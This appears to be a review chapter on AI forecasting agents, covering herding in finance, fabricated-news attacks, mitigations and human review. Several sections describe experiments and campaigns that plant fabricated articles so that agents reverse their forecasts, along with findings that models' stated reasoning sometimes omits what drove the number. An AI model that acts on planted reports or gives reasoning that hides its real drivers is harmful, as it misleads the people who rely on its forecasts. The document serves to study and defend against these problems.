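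All three have used the same report, so the price should have stopped at 40 cents. An agent that finds five copies of an article can at least compare the texts, but it can't tell from a price what evidence traders used. Each agent would need to work out whether earlier traders had already seen the report.

Other traders have a reason to stop this loop, since anyone who realises that the event has only a 40% chance can sell at 73 cents and expect to gain 33 cents per contract. The loop is therefore most likely where few people trade, or where most of the money follows agents that make the same mistake. Even without such a mistake, a market in which most agents copied the price would react slowly to news, because few of them would trade on it.

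Evidence for the loop comes mainly from simulations. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes a simulated market with up to 1,000 AI investors in which optimistic beliefs spread and produced self-fulfilling bubbles. The survey found no study that had measured herding among AI agents in live trading.

### Shared models in finance

Financial regulators worry that many firms will rely on the same few models. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June of larger price swings if trading agents react in unison, and said that new regulation might be necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The Bank is also exploring "kill switches" for trading (Computer Weekly, 2026, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*).

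In November, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information. The Bank warned that increasingly autonomous systems could amplify volatility and make it harder for firms to raise cash (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). One committee member, Jonathan Hall, also raised the possibility that agents could collude (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

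Bodies outside Britain have also raised concerns. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) lists the International Monetary Fund, the Financial Stability Board and the international body of securities regulators among those that have flagged herding or dependence on a few providers. It also cites figures showing that one provider had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use in September 2026, and that three received 88% of companies' spending on AI models in 2025. These figures cover all uses of AI, so they don't show how many traders rely on the same model's forecasts.

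Using a different provider may not make forecasts much more independent. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same 64 trading scenarios. The part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value was subtracted, and the remaining trades were compared. These were more alike for more capable models, but two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies. Averaging any number of such models would still leave about half of one model's variance.

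Acting alike can be useful when the agents' information is right. Ross and colleagues also simulated markets in which AI agents traded alongside others that traded at random. The more AI agents took part, the closer the price stayed to the true value. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. In markets with only AI agents, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. Every trade had moved the price in the right direction with neutral comments, but only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's trades did with the misleading ones.

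This test was extreme because all the AI agents in a market ran on the same model and read the same comments, which told them to trade on the lower value. Real traders use different models and sources, and some would profit from correcting the price.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes Federal Reserve experiments in which AI agents herded (followed other traders) less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. This is compatible with the results above, because agents that never look at one another can still make the same trade if they run on similar models and read the same news.

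Zhang cites a study of real markets which found that trading in hard-to-analyse companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. This is some indirect evidence that investors had begun to share a model's errors, though other changes in the market at the time could have had the same effect.

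## Can planted news articles move a forecast?

In experiments, a single fabricated news article has reversed most of the forecasts that disagreed with it, including forecasts by recent commercial models. No publicly known case involves a forecast that someone relied on, but several groups already publish slanted material that chatbots read and cite.

An agent that searches the open web reads whatever people publish there, including paid press releases and newly created sites. Planted articles differ from ordinary source bias because someone is trying to mislead the agent, and that person can choose which question to target, which way to push the forecast and when.

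A trader might plant a false report to raise the price of prediction-market contracts they hold, and a campaign or a government might plant one to make its victory look likely. Fabricated news moved markets before AI agents started reading the news. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, cite a false takeover offer that raised the cosmetics company Avon's share price by 20% in 2015. They also cite a 2021 press release that falsely announced a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin. Litecoin's price rose about 30% before Walmart denied the story.

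### An experiment with small models

*The Corroboration Illusion* mainly studied planted articles, though it also found that ordinary news made small models overestimate the chance of most events. It used 500 resolved ForecastBench questions and 17.4 million news articles from about 10,600 publishers. The researchers let the forecasters search only articles collected in the 60 days before each forecast date, to keep out reports of the outcomes. They then added fabricated articles that supported one answer and compared the new forecasts with the originals.

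The experiment used three forecasters. The first two, one plain and one cautious, used the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. The cautious one kept fewer articles and had instructions to rely on base rates. The third used an eight-billion-parameter model from a different family.

One fabricated article per question moved 56% of the plain system's forecasts across 50%, counting only forecasts that started on the opposite side of 50% from the article. Five articles moved 74% and ten moved 89%. When the researchers always planted articles that opposed the system's original forecast, five articles moved 69% of the plain system's forecasts and 73% of the cautious system's. The cautious system was the most accurate of the three that used news, but its Brier score worsened from 0.18 to 0.37, far worse than answering 50% every time.

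One question was whether Tether, the company behind a widely used digital dollar, would become insolvent in 2025. The market price implied a 9% chance and the plain system gave 15%. After reading five fabricated articles, the system gave 95%. Tether did not become insolvent, so the forecast's Brier score worsened from 0.02 to 0.90.

Some of the movement was unrelated to the articles' slant. Forecasts can cross 50% between identical runs, and any new article on the topic might move them. As a control, the researchers added five fabricated articles that gave equal weight to both sides. These moved 30% of the eligible forecasts from below 50% to above it, compared with 74% for the articles that argued for "yes". The difference of 44 percentage points is a better estimate of the slant's effect. The balanced articles also account for nearly a quarter of the damage to the cautious system's Brier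 score. The 56% figure for a single article has no control subtracted, so it overstates the slant's effect.

Articles arguing for "no" improved the plain system's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.217, because its original forecasts were much too high. Someone who checked only the average score would have concluded that the system was getting better.

### Why publisher names and stricter filtering did not help

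The named publisher made almost no difference to the forecasts. The same articles raised them by 21.5 percentage points when attributed to a major wire service, 21.2 when attributed to an obscure website and 21.4 when attributed to an outlet common in the collection. A careful reader would find a report of a bankruptcy more convincing from Reuters than from an unknown site. The model may have ignored the publisher, or it may not have received the name, because the system reduced each article to bullet points before forecasting and its instructions didn't ask for the source.

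The cautious system was better calibrated than the plain one, but planted articles shifted its forecasts more. Five articles arguing for "yes" raised the cautious system's forecasts by 22 points and the plain system's by 18, after subtracting the effect of balanced articles.

The relevance filter is the likely reason. The fabricated articles addressed the exact question being forecast, so the filter rated them 5.8 out of 6 on average, compared with 3.4 for genuine articles. A stricter filter therefore removed mostly genuine news. The cautious system kept at most five articles per question, of which an average of 3.7 were fabricated. The plain system kept up to ten, of which an average of 4.1 were fabricated.

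This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the two systems also had different instructions. The cautious system had been told to be sceptical of reports from a single source. This instruction may not have helped, because five articles with the same story look like several sources.

The researchers also tried three defences: accepting only certain publishers, making a separate forecast from each article and taking the median, and screening out text that looked machine-written. Each helped under some conditions and failed under others. Taking the median of separate forecasts also improved the plain system's score from 0.250 to 0.222 when there were no planted articles.

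These forecasters were weak even without planted articles. The cautious system scored 0.184 (lower is better), while market prices scored 0.074 on the same questions and always forecasting the 15% base rate would have scored 0.127. Models that treat almost any article on the topic as strong evidence are easy to mislead, so we can infer little about the best agents from these results alone.

### Tests on stronger systems

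Zhang and Stadie tested five much more capable models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.20, although their developers had released stronger ones by December 2026. In the first test, the researchers put one fabricated article among the five passages that a model read before forecasting. On 183 questions about share prices, the article reversed 82% of the forecasts that had pointed the other way. On 308 prediction-market questions, it reversed 74%, including 88% in politics and 51% in sports.

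A fabricated news article changed 64% of the system's share-price forecasts, whereas running the system again without the article reversed only 17%. A genuine article in the same position changed 22%, but the comparison is somewhat uneven because genuine articles seldom report events as important to the question as invented ones do.

A model that believed such a report would be right to change its forecast, but how much should it doubt the report? Suppose a company has a 1% chance of going bankrupt this month. If it does, there is an 80% chance that a news outlet will report it, and if it doesn't, there is a 1% chance that an outlet will report a bankruptcy by mistake. A report of bankruptcy should then raise the forecast to 45%. If there is also a 10% chance that someone plants such a report whether or not the company goes bankrupt, the forecast should rise to only 7%. Nobody knows how often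 people plant such reports, and an agent that is too suspicious would miss real bankruptcies.

The invented event was the stated reason for 95% of the forecasts the models made after a single search, and only 6% of those explanations expressed any doubt that it was real.

In the second test, the systems had to find the article themselves. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading forecasting systems, Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system, from their published descriptions, and compared them with a simple system that searches once. The table gives the share of opposing forecasts that ended up on the fabricated article's side:

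| Questions | Single search | AIA Forecaster | Grok system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 33% | 33% | 41% |
| Sports | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| Politics | 31% | 63% | 74% |
| Economic releases | 30% | 46% | 57% |

The two elaborate systems found the article in 83–98% of runs, depending on the topic, while the system that runs a single search found it in 17–33%. The elaborate systems run many searches with different wording, which normally helps them forecast well but also makes them likely to find a planted article. The equal figures for share prices are misleading, because most of the simple system's reversals there happened at random in runs where it never found the article.

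Combining forecasts gave only partial protection, since many of the agents had read the same article. When the researchers made sure every agent saw the article, the AIA Forecaster's supervisor noted in 29% of runs that the event appeared in only one report or was missing from other coverage. But it replaced the agents' average in only 10 of 300 runs.

Asking a model to pick out fabricated articles doesn't solve the problem. When shown one passage at a time, the models flagged 98% of the fabricated articles but also 46% of the genuine ones, because they couldn't check recent events. If one article in 1,000 were fabricated, only about one in 470 flagged articles would actually be fake.

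Zhang and Stadie tested two defences, one that removed suspect passages and one that kept the evidence for separate runs apart. Each stopped a single fabricated article but failed against other forms of the attack. When there was no attack, using both defences changed 29% of decisions, compared with 9% when the undefended system was run again. Systems that search the open web can't use the second defence in the form tested, because it requires control of the whole news archive.

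The planted articles only slightly changed the models' average accuracy in predicting the direction of share prices, from 48% to 52%. But when the article pointed the wrong way, accuracy fell from 50% to 15%, and when it pointed the right way, accuracy rose from 46% to 86%. The articles pointed the right way about half the time, so the two effects mostly cancelled out. A company that monitored only its agent's average accuracy would miss the articles' influence on individual forecasts.

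A confident forecast doesn't mean the evidence behind it is sound. Models tended to make larger predictions after reading two fabricated articles that contradicted each other than they did without the articles. In one example, a model predicted that Texas Instruments shares would rise by 4.0% over five days, but when it read the same two articles in the opposite order, it predicted a fall of 6.5%. The order usually had a much smaller effect.

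The effect was weaker for longer-range forecasts. On a separate set of share-price questions from ForecastBench, a fabricated article reversed 72% of the seven-day forecasts that had disagreed with it, but 54% of such 30-day forecasts.

These results probably overstate the danger on the live web. The systems searched archives of about 3,000–4,500 passages, where a planted article competes with far fewer others than it would on the internet. The archives also contained no denials, which a real company would probably issue quickly after a false report of a large fine. Zhang and Stadie did not test the AI companies' own systems, whose search services may rank unknown sites lower.

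*The Corroboration Illusion* cites an earlier trial from FutureX, a benchmark for forecasting agents, that tested commercial agents on the live web. In five scenarios, the user's question contained a link to a fake news site. The questions, from July 2025, covered a ceasefire, the New York mayoral election and three sports and gaming championships. The site misled agents from OpenAI, ByteDance and Alibaba in all five cases, although they also consulted other sources. It never misled Google's Gemini agent, which refused to cite it.

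The link made the test much easier for the attacker, because a new site probably wouldn't appear in the agents' own searches. Five cases with 2025 agents can't show how often this would work today, but Gemini's results suggest that some search services already give useful protection.

### Attempts to reach AI readers

The best-known suspected attempt to influence AI systems is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish material from Russian state media and similar sources. According to the online journal Ridl, the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, found that the sites publish about three million articles a year and attract almost no human readers, and inferred that the articles are meant for machines. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, a company that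 tracks misinformation, reached the same conclusion. The inference is reasonable, but it is based on the network's behaviour rather than on any known statement of its aims.

NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Its questions were about those claims, so the rate for ordinary questions should be much lower. In July 2026, Nilsson-Julien reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that researchers had again found mainstream chatbots citing Russian propaganda.

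Some of this material may also reach models through training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training data. The archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny share of the roughly two billion pages Common Crawl collects each month, and developers filter the data before training. DFRLab got an older Llama model to reproduce an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. It could not do so with material from another Russian operation, although the archive contained nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. For forecasts about current events, search results are probably the more direct route, since a new article can appear in them long before developers train another model.

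An American case from October 2026 is closer to what a forecasting agent might read. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes sites of unknown origin that targeted important US House races. One site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate. *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that in a test by the American broadcaster NPR, ChatGPT cited the sites in 19 responses, about half of the total. Google's products did not promote the sites.

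NPR could not find out who ran the sites or whether they were meant for chatbots, voters or both. NPR also asked about the candidates rather than their chances of winning. An agent forecasting one of these races might read the same pages. But a page that praises a candidate's policies should affect a forecast much less than a false report that the opponent has withdrawn.

No published investigation appears to have traced a change in a real forecast to a planted article. Such cases would be hard to find, because a single wrong forecast is weak evidence of tampering and a planted article may not change the agent's average accuracy. An investigator would need a record of what the agent read, and would have to rerun the forecast several times with and without the suspect article to rule out chance.

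## What can be built into the agent to limit these risks?

Developers can reduce several of these risks by changing how an agent counts its sources, combines evidence and reports the result. Some of these changes have also made forecasts more accurate in tests. None of them can make up for evidence the agent never found.

### Choosing and counting sources

To avoid counting copies as separate evidence, an agent can trace each document's provenance, meaning the original report behind it, and count each original once. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, include this step in a method for turning collected documents into a forecast. A language model labels each document with the source it came from, and a program groups documents with matching labels and keeps one from each group. They compared three ways of grouping the same documents on 60 questions (lower is better for both measures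 of error):

| Grouping | Documents kept per question | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| By original source | 4.4 | 0.206 | 0.088 |
| By website | 3.7 | 0.214 | 0.080 |

Both kinds of grouping did better than none, but 60 questions are too few to show which is better. The model writes each label from a single document, so a rewritten story that doesn't credit its source will probably count as a separate report. Keeping only one document per source also discards any new information in the others.

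Restricting the agent to verified publishers is meant to keep out planted articles and anonymous websites, but it had mixed results in tests with planted articles. Reputable publishers also report what interested parties say, as in the Nigerian strike forecast. Xu and colleagues warn that a vetted collection may be less up to date than the open web. It may also leave out the local press, which would make gaps in coverage worse.

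An agent can also go wrong by searching only for the event it is forecasting and finding reasons to expect it. Searching for contrary evidence and base rates addresses this problem. In Alur and colleagues' system, the supervisor's useful searches often looked up a base rate or checked a claim in one of the forecasts. The published gain is for the supervisor as a whole, so it doesn't show how much these searches contributed.

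A base rate helps only if it fits the question. When Chen and colleagues removed the base rate from their method, its Brier score worsened from 0.206 to 0.281. But when Murphy gave a model without search or tools a standard base rate for each type of question, its score on dataset questions worsened from 0.162 to 0.231. Murphy attributes this to the base rates not being specific enough. The score of the full agent, which could look up better data, hardly changed.

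Telling a model to think critically may not be enough to make it give contrary evidence proper weight. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests for confirmation bias by checking whether a model's first forecast predicts how it will revise that forecast. A rational forecaster's revisions should not be predictable in this way, because anyone who expects to end up at 80% should already be at 80%. If forecasts above 50% tend to rise as the model reasons and those below 50% tend to fall, the model is entrenching its first view. The study found this pattern across model families, even when prompts called for critical thinking, and the pattern was associated with lower forecasting accuracy.

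Another approach is to have an agent represent the other side. Wang and colleagues had separate agents reason as the participants in an event, then grouped their predictions and chose an answer by a reliability score. With an older Llama model, the system answered 82.3% of questions correctly, compared with 79.5% for a human crowd. Like searching for both answers, this approach does not show how strong each side's evidence is.

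### Assessing each document separately

Most agents read all their documents together and then write a number, so nobody can tell how much each document contributed. LEAP shows the model one document at a time, without the other documents or the forecast so far, and has it judge how well that document fits each possible answer. For a yes-or-no question, the program in effect starts from the odds implied by the base rate and multiplies them by one ratio per document. It then repeats the calculation, leaving out one document at a time, to show how far each one moved the forecast.

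LEAP forecast an 80% chance that Georgia would win the 2026 Rugby Europe Championship, which it did. The official tournament page accounted for 36 percentage points of this, so the forecast would have been 44% without it. When the same model read the same documents together, its most likely winner was Portugal, at 33%.

Chen and colleagues tested five models on 347 tasks, 157 of them forecasts and the rest questions about existing facts. LEAP raised the share of correct answers for every model, by about 2–8 percentage points. It improved the Brier score for three models and left it about the same for the other two. On the 60 questions, the ordinary method scored 0.269 and LEAP scored 0.206. Giving the ordinary method the same base rate improved its score only to 0.251, so most of LEAP's gain came from something other than the base rate.

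All five models were small or cheap, and reading everything at once may hurt stronger models less. Assessing documents separately can also miss how they bear on one another. For example, a model can make little use of a report that a court has annulled a strike ballot if it cannot see the report of the ballot.

Reviewers can use the record of contributions to find mistakes in LEAP itself. In a forecast of Apple's highest share price on January 23, 2026, LEAP rightly rejected an analyst's $190 target, which was not an estimate of that day's price. But it had built its starting estimate from the last seven daily highs, and then counted the most recent one again as evidence. The published figures imply that the standard deviation would have been about $6.40 without this duplicate, instead of $5.70, so the double counting made the forecast look more certain than it should have. A reviewer could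 find this error from the record, but not from an ordinary agent's final number.

Chen and colleagues caution that an audit trail does not remove bias from the evidence collected, which may be "incomplete, biased, outdated, or unevenly representative". If every document comes from one side of a dispute, the forecast will be biased even though the audit trail shows exactly how much each document contributed to it.

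### Keeping a running summary

Murphy's agent, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, addresses the loss of information during a long search. After each step, the model rewrites a short summary of its current probability, its confidence, the main evidence on each side and the open questions. A reviewer can then see which step changed the forecast, as in the "Gulf of America" example.

Murphy tested versions of the agent without the summary or without search on 400 past questions. Converted from Murphy's own scale, the Brier scores were:

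| Version | Market questions | Dataset questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 0.052 | 0.146 |
| No running summary | 0.065 | 0.175 |
| No search | 0.098 | 0.151 |

On market questions, search mattered far more than the summary. Murphy describes the summary as almost as important as search, which is true of the average over both kinds of question. The summary is also less reliable than LEAP's record, because the model writes both the evidence and the probability, and no fixed calculation connects them.

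### Checking that forecasts agree with one another

Agents usually answer each question separately, so their forecasts can contradict one another. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) describes three language models that each forecast a different, mutually exclusive result of the 2026 New York governor's race. They gave probabilities of 83%, 26% and 24%, which add up to 133%, so a plan that used all three would rely on at least one forecast that was too high.

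Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, set out ten rules that related forecasts must obey. One of them applies to conditional forecasts:

P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × (1 − P(B))

An agent can be built to check whether its forecasts are consistent with each other. Suppose it gives a 60% chance that the opposition wins an election, a 53% chance of a bad economy if the opposition wins, and a 33% chance if it doesn't. Its overall forecast of a bad economy must then be 0.53 × 0.60 + 0.33 × 0.40, or 45%. If it gives 60% when asked directly, at least one of these probabilities must be wrong. This check doesn't require knowing the outcome, so it works even for long-range and conditional forecasts, where track records are most limited.

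*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures inconsistency by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts. In one case, a model gave 40% and 38.3% to two neighbouring ranges for a share's return, but 81.7% to the two ranges combined. Anyone who bought the two separate bets and sold the combined one at these prices would gain 3.3 cents per dollar of payout, whatever the share's return.

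Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% to 20% of the amount staked. The more consistent models tended to be more accurate. Adding a news headline about the company made the main model's forecasts much less consistent, and irrelevant details could increase the inconsistency tenfold.

A consistency check can show that at least one forecast is wrong, but forecasts that pass it may all be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. Forecasts distorted by a planted article can also pass the check if the article raises the forecast probability of a bankruptcy to 95% and lowers that of survival to 5%.

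Correcting inconsistent forecasts is harder than finding them. Suppose an agent gives a strike a 72% chance and, when asked separately, gives "no strike" a 45% chance. Subtracting 8.5 points from each makes them add up to 100%, but if the 72% came from a misread document, it would be better to keep the 45% and lower the chance of a strike to 55%. Paleka and colleagues tried to correct forecasts using only the probabilities. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but not on other rules, and it didn't improve accuracy.

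A newer method also uses the reasoning behind each forecast. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had a language model write related questions for each forecasting question, such as the opposite event and stricter or looser versions. A GPT-5.1 agent answered all the questions, and a small model trained for the task then used the answers and reasoning together to revise the forecasts. On 1,587 ForecastBench questions, the Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and measures of inconsistency fell by 82–90%.

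Averaging ten runs, which is a simpler way to use extra computing power, improved the score by 6.6%. The new method improved it by only 2.7% without the written reasoning. The test relied on a search engine's date filter to exclude pages from after the cutoff. Each related question gave the agent another chance to find a page the filter had missed, so leaks may explain part of the improvement.

### Do the stated reasons show what drove the number?

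An agent's stated reasons are useful for finding claims to check, but they do not reliably show what drove its forecast. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* by removing one news article at a time from the documents given to a small forecasting model. In 460 cases, the removal moved the model's stated probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it usually does between runs.

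The true share of hidden influences may be lower. Each probability was the average of only three runs, so some of the movements were probably due to chance, and those would also leave the reasoning unchanged. The researchers measured changes in the reasoning by comparing its wording, which is a crude test.

The reasons were more revealing when the researchers added a misleading article. The model accepted and cited the article on 81% of 489 questions, and accepted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. A reviewer who reads the reasons therefore has a good chance of seeing the false claim, though the text may give no sign that it is false.

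Sarfati and colleagues also made a larger model answer without writing any reasoning. It gave its usual answer on 67% of questions, with nearly the same confidence, and reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. This fits the 2025 finding that models tend to entrench their first view as they reason.

Reading the model's internal activity may give a better measure of confidence. A small classifier trained on that activity had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. Customers of closed commercial models can't use this method because they can't see the internal activity. They can still rerun the agent with and without a document, if they remove every copy of it for the run without it.

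### Ranges and the spread between runs

For quantities such as inflation, the agent can show its uncertainty by giving a range instead of a single number. One method, conformal prediction, sets the width of the range from past errors. If 90% of past forecasts were within 0.4 percentage points of the outcome, the range extends 0.4 points on either side of the next forecast.

Xu and colleagues note that this guarantees the stated coverage only on average, and only if new cases resemble the old ones. Like calibrated probabilities, ranges that contain 90% of all outcomes can therefore fail in most crises.

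For a yes-or-no event, the agent can report how much its forecasts vary over several runs. This warns the user when the answer depends heavily on what a particular search happened to find, but it does not reveal an error that all the runs share.

The spread also depends on how much randomness the developer allows in the model's output. When Sarfati and colleagues raised that setting, the share of runs that agreed on the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed at about 37%. *Proxy Confidence* (2026), a study of agents that use software tools, found that agreement between runs stops being useful for detecting errors as the output becomes nearly deterministic. A narrow spread is therefore informative only if the agent's settings stay fixed and its past spreads can be compared with its errors.

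### Declining to answer and flagging unfamiliar questions

Sometimes an agent should report that it has found nothing useful. In one test, LEAP kept no evidence on which of four dates was correct and gave each a 25% chance, while the ordinary method assigned 63% to a wrong date. The 25% accurately reflects the lack of evidence, but the agent should also state that no evidence supports it, or a reader may mistake it for a research finding.

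Models are not good at deciding when to decline to answer. *EARS* (2026) cites a benchmark in which even strong reasoning models often answered when they should have abstained. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that training models to abstain helps mostly by improving their answers, not their decisions about when to abstain. Bad evidence can also override a model's caution. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), fabricated evidence led agents to commit to forecasts of prices, sports fixtures and rainfall that nobody could have known.

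An agent that sets aside its low-confidence answers is more accurate on the rest than one that sets answers aside at random. On the largest set of tasks in *Proxy Confidence*, keeping only the more confident half of the agents' actions raised accuracy from 69% to 74%. These were software tasks, so the figures may not carry over to forecasting.

Declining questions can also make an agent look better without improving any forecast. If an agent has an average Brier score of 0.10 on 80 questions and 0.25 on 20 harder ones, its overall average is 0.13. If it declines the harder ones, its average improves to 0.10. A published score should therefore come with the share of questions the agent declined.

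The agent could flag unfamiliar questions to warn users that its track record may not apply. A simple version could count the resolved questions it has forecast on the same topic, with a similar deadline and base rate, and flag the question if there were few. Deciding what counts as similar is hard, because a question about an unfamiliar banking crisis may look like many routine questions about banks.

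### A forecast report that a reviewer could use

Suppose a shipping company wants to know whether dockworkers will strike at a port before March 31. The agent finds six documents: the result of a strike ballot on the union's website, four articles that repeat one threat by the union's leader, and an announcement that a mediator has joined the talks. An invented report might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
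|---|---|
| Probability of a strike | 46% |
| Base rate | 15% of threatened strikes go ahead |
| Independent sources | 3, from 6 documents |
| Item that moved the estimate most | Ballot result on the union's website |
| Estimate without that item | 17% |
| Spread over ten runs | 39–53% |
| Resolved questions of this kind | 12 |

The base rate of 15% gives odds of 0.176. The agent judges the ballot result four times as likely if a strike is coming as if it isn't, the leader's threat twice as likely, and the mediator's arrival 0.6 times as likely. The odds become

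0.176 × 4 × 2 × 0.6 ≈ 0.85

which is a probability of 46%. Without the ballot result, the odds are 0.21 and the probability is 17%. If the agent had counted the four copies of the threat separately, it would have multiplied the odds by 2⁴ instead of 2 and forecast 87%.

If the company would reroute its ships at any risk above 20%, the decision depends on the ballot. The reviewer can therefore start with one document instead of six, and check that the vote took place and covers this port. The 12 resolved questions in the last entry are far too few to establish how well the agent forecasts strikes.

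The report does not show whether the ratios are right. A reviewer who thinks that unions usually win such ballots, whether or not they go on to strike, might use a ratio of 1.5 instead of 4. That would lower the forecast to 24%, still above the company's threshold but much closer to it. The report also does not reveal sources that the agent missed, such as an employer's offer that only the local paper covered.

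### Which measures have test results?

Grouping copies, assessing documents separately, keeping a running summary and correcting inconsistent forecasts have all improved accuracy in forecasting tests. Each method's developers ran those tests, mostly on past questions, and few have compared the methods with one another. Conformal ranges have a mathematical guarantee, but it is weakest in a crisis. Declining to answer has been studied mostly on tasks other than forecasting, and publisher restrictions have had mixed results.

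Compulsory searches for contrary evidence, flags for unfamiliar questions and the report format above are supported by argument, not by any of these tests. Chen and colleagues tested LEAP without human participants, so they measured whether the method improves forecasts, not whether its record helps reviewers catch mistakes.

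## What can the organisation that uses the forecast do?

The usual proposal is human review, in which a person approves, changes or rejects each AI forecast before anyone acts on it. Good Judgment, which uses AI in much of its work, always keeps people involved in forecasts for clients. A reviewer may know something that no search would find, such as what a supplier said on the phone that morning. Review also matters because someone has to be accountable for the decision, and an agent can't be.

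A reviewer who accepts every forecast the agent makes only adds delay, and one who forecasts worse than the agent may replace good forecasts with bad ones.

### Does a reviewer improve on the agent?

People working with AI usually do better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI does better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. The pairs scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below the better of the person and the AI.

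Whether pairing people with an AI helped depended on which was better at the task alone. Where people were better, the pair outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In a bird identification task with the same set-up, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong.

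Most of those systems are now obsolete, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022–23 alone showed no overall gain or loss. The same three researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers 420 papers. The pairs again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the pairs did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors are likely. Still, the result is similar to the one from 2024, which is good evidence that better AI has not solved the problem.

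Few of these experiments were about forecasting. One exception is *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026). While fundraising was still under way, models and people ranked 30 projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by how much money they would raise. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the outcome. The best of three business-school-trained experts reached 0.45 and the worst 0.04. Combining the best model with the best expert gave 0.67, worse than the model alone. Csaszar and colleagues call this an "augmentation trap". But they merged finished rankings, so the experts had no chance to find mistakes in the model's reasoning.

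That result is expected when a weaker forecaster gets too much weight. If the person's and the agent's errors are independent and unbiased, an equal average of their forecasts beats the agent's forecast alone only when the person's error variance is less than three times the agent's. If the agent is typically off by 14 percentage points, averaging helps only if the person is typically off by less than about 24.

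Other studies are more favourable to people. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, ran prediction markets on whether 30 published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the study. Markets in which people traded alongside simple AI traders mostly matched or beat markets without people, except in marketing and education. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI answered 81.7% of quiz questions correctly. Always picking the better of a team's two AI answers would have scored about 75%. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AI answers, so if these figures cover the same questions, most of those answers must have been right. But a quiz player can often recognise a correct answer, which a forecaster can't do until the event.

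It is not clear which forecasts benefit most from a human reviewer. Chakravorti and colleagues describe a large retail experiment in which automated forecasts did best when demand was uncertain and the horizon short, while people helped when conditions were stable and the horizon long. They also describe a study that found human judgment essential in rare or unexpected situations. An uncertain situation can be noisy, in which case a reviewer tends to react to the noise, or unprecedented, in which case the agent has little to learn from.

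A reviewer must also leave good recommendations alone. Suppose a reviewer overrules 40% of an agent's wrong recommendations and 3% of its right ones:

| Wrong recommendations in 100 | Corrected by the reviewer | Right ones overruled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 8 | 2.4 | 14.4 |

When 5% of an agent's recommendations are wrong, review reduces the number of errors only if reviewers are more than 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong recommendation as a right one. When 20% are wrong, they need to be more than four times as likely. A reviewer who is ten times as likely would add errors in the first case and reduce them in the second. Review is therefore most useful for the kinds of question on which the agent has a poor record or none. It can also be worthwhile for an accurate agent if the errors it corrects, such as missed disasters, do much more harm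 than the ones it introduces, such as false alarms.

### Getting reviewers to think for themselves

Accepting an agent's answer can be a sensible choice for a reviewer even when it is a bad one for the organisation. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show this with a simple model. Let P be the reviewer's chance of being right after doing the work, and let E be the cost of that effort. Let S be what the reviewer personally gains from a right answer plus what they lose from a wrong one. The reviewer does best by accepting the AI's answer whenever its chance of being right is at least

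P − E / S

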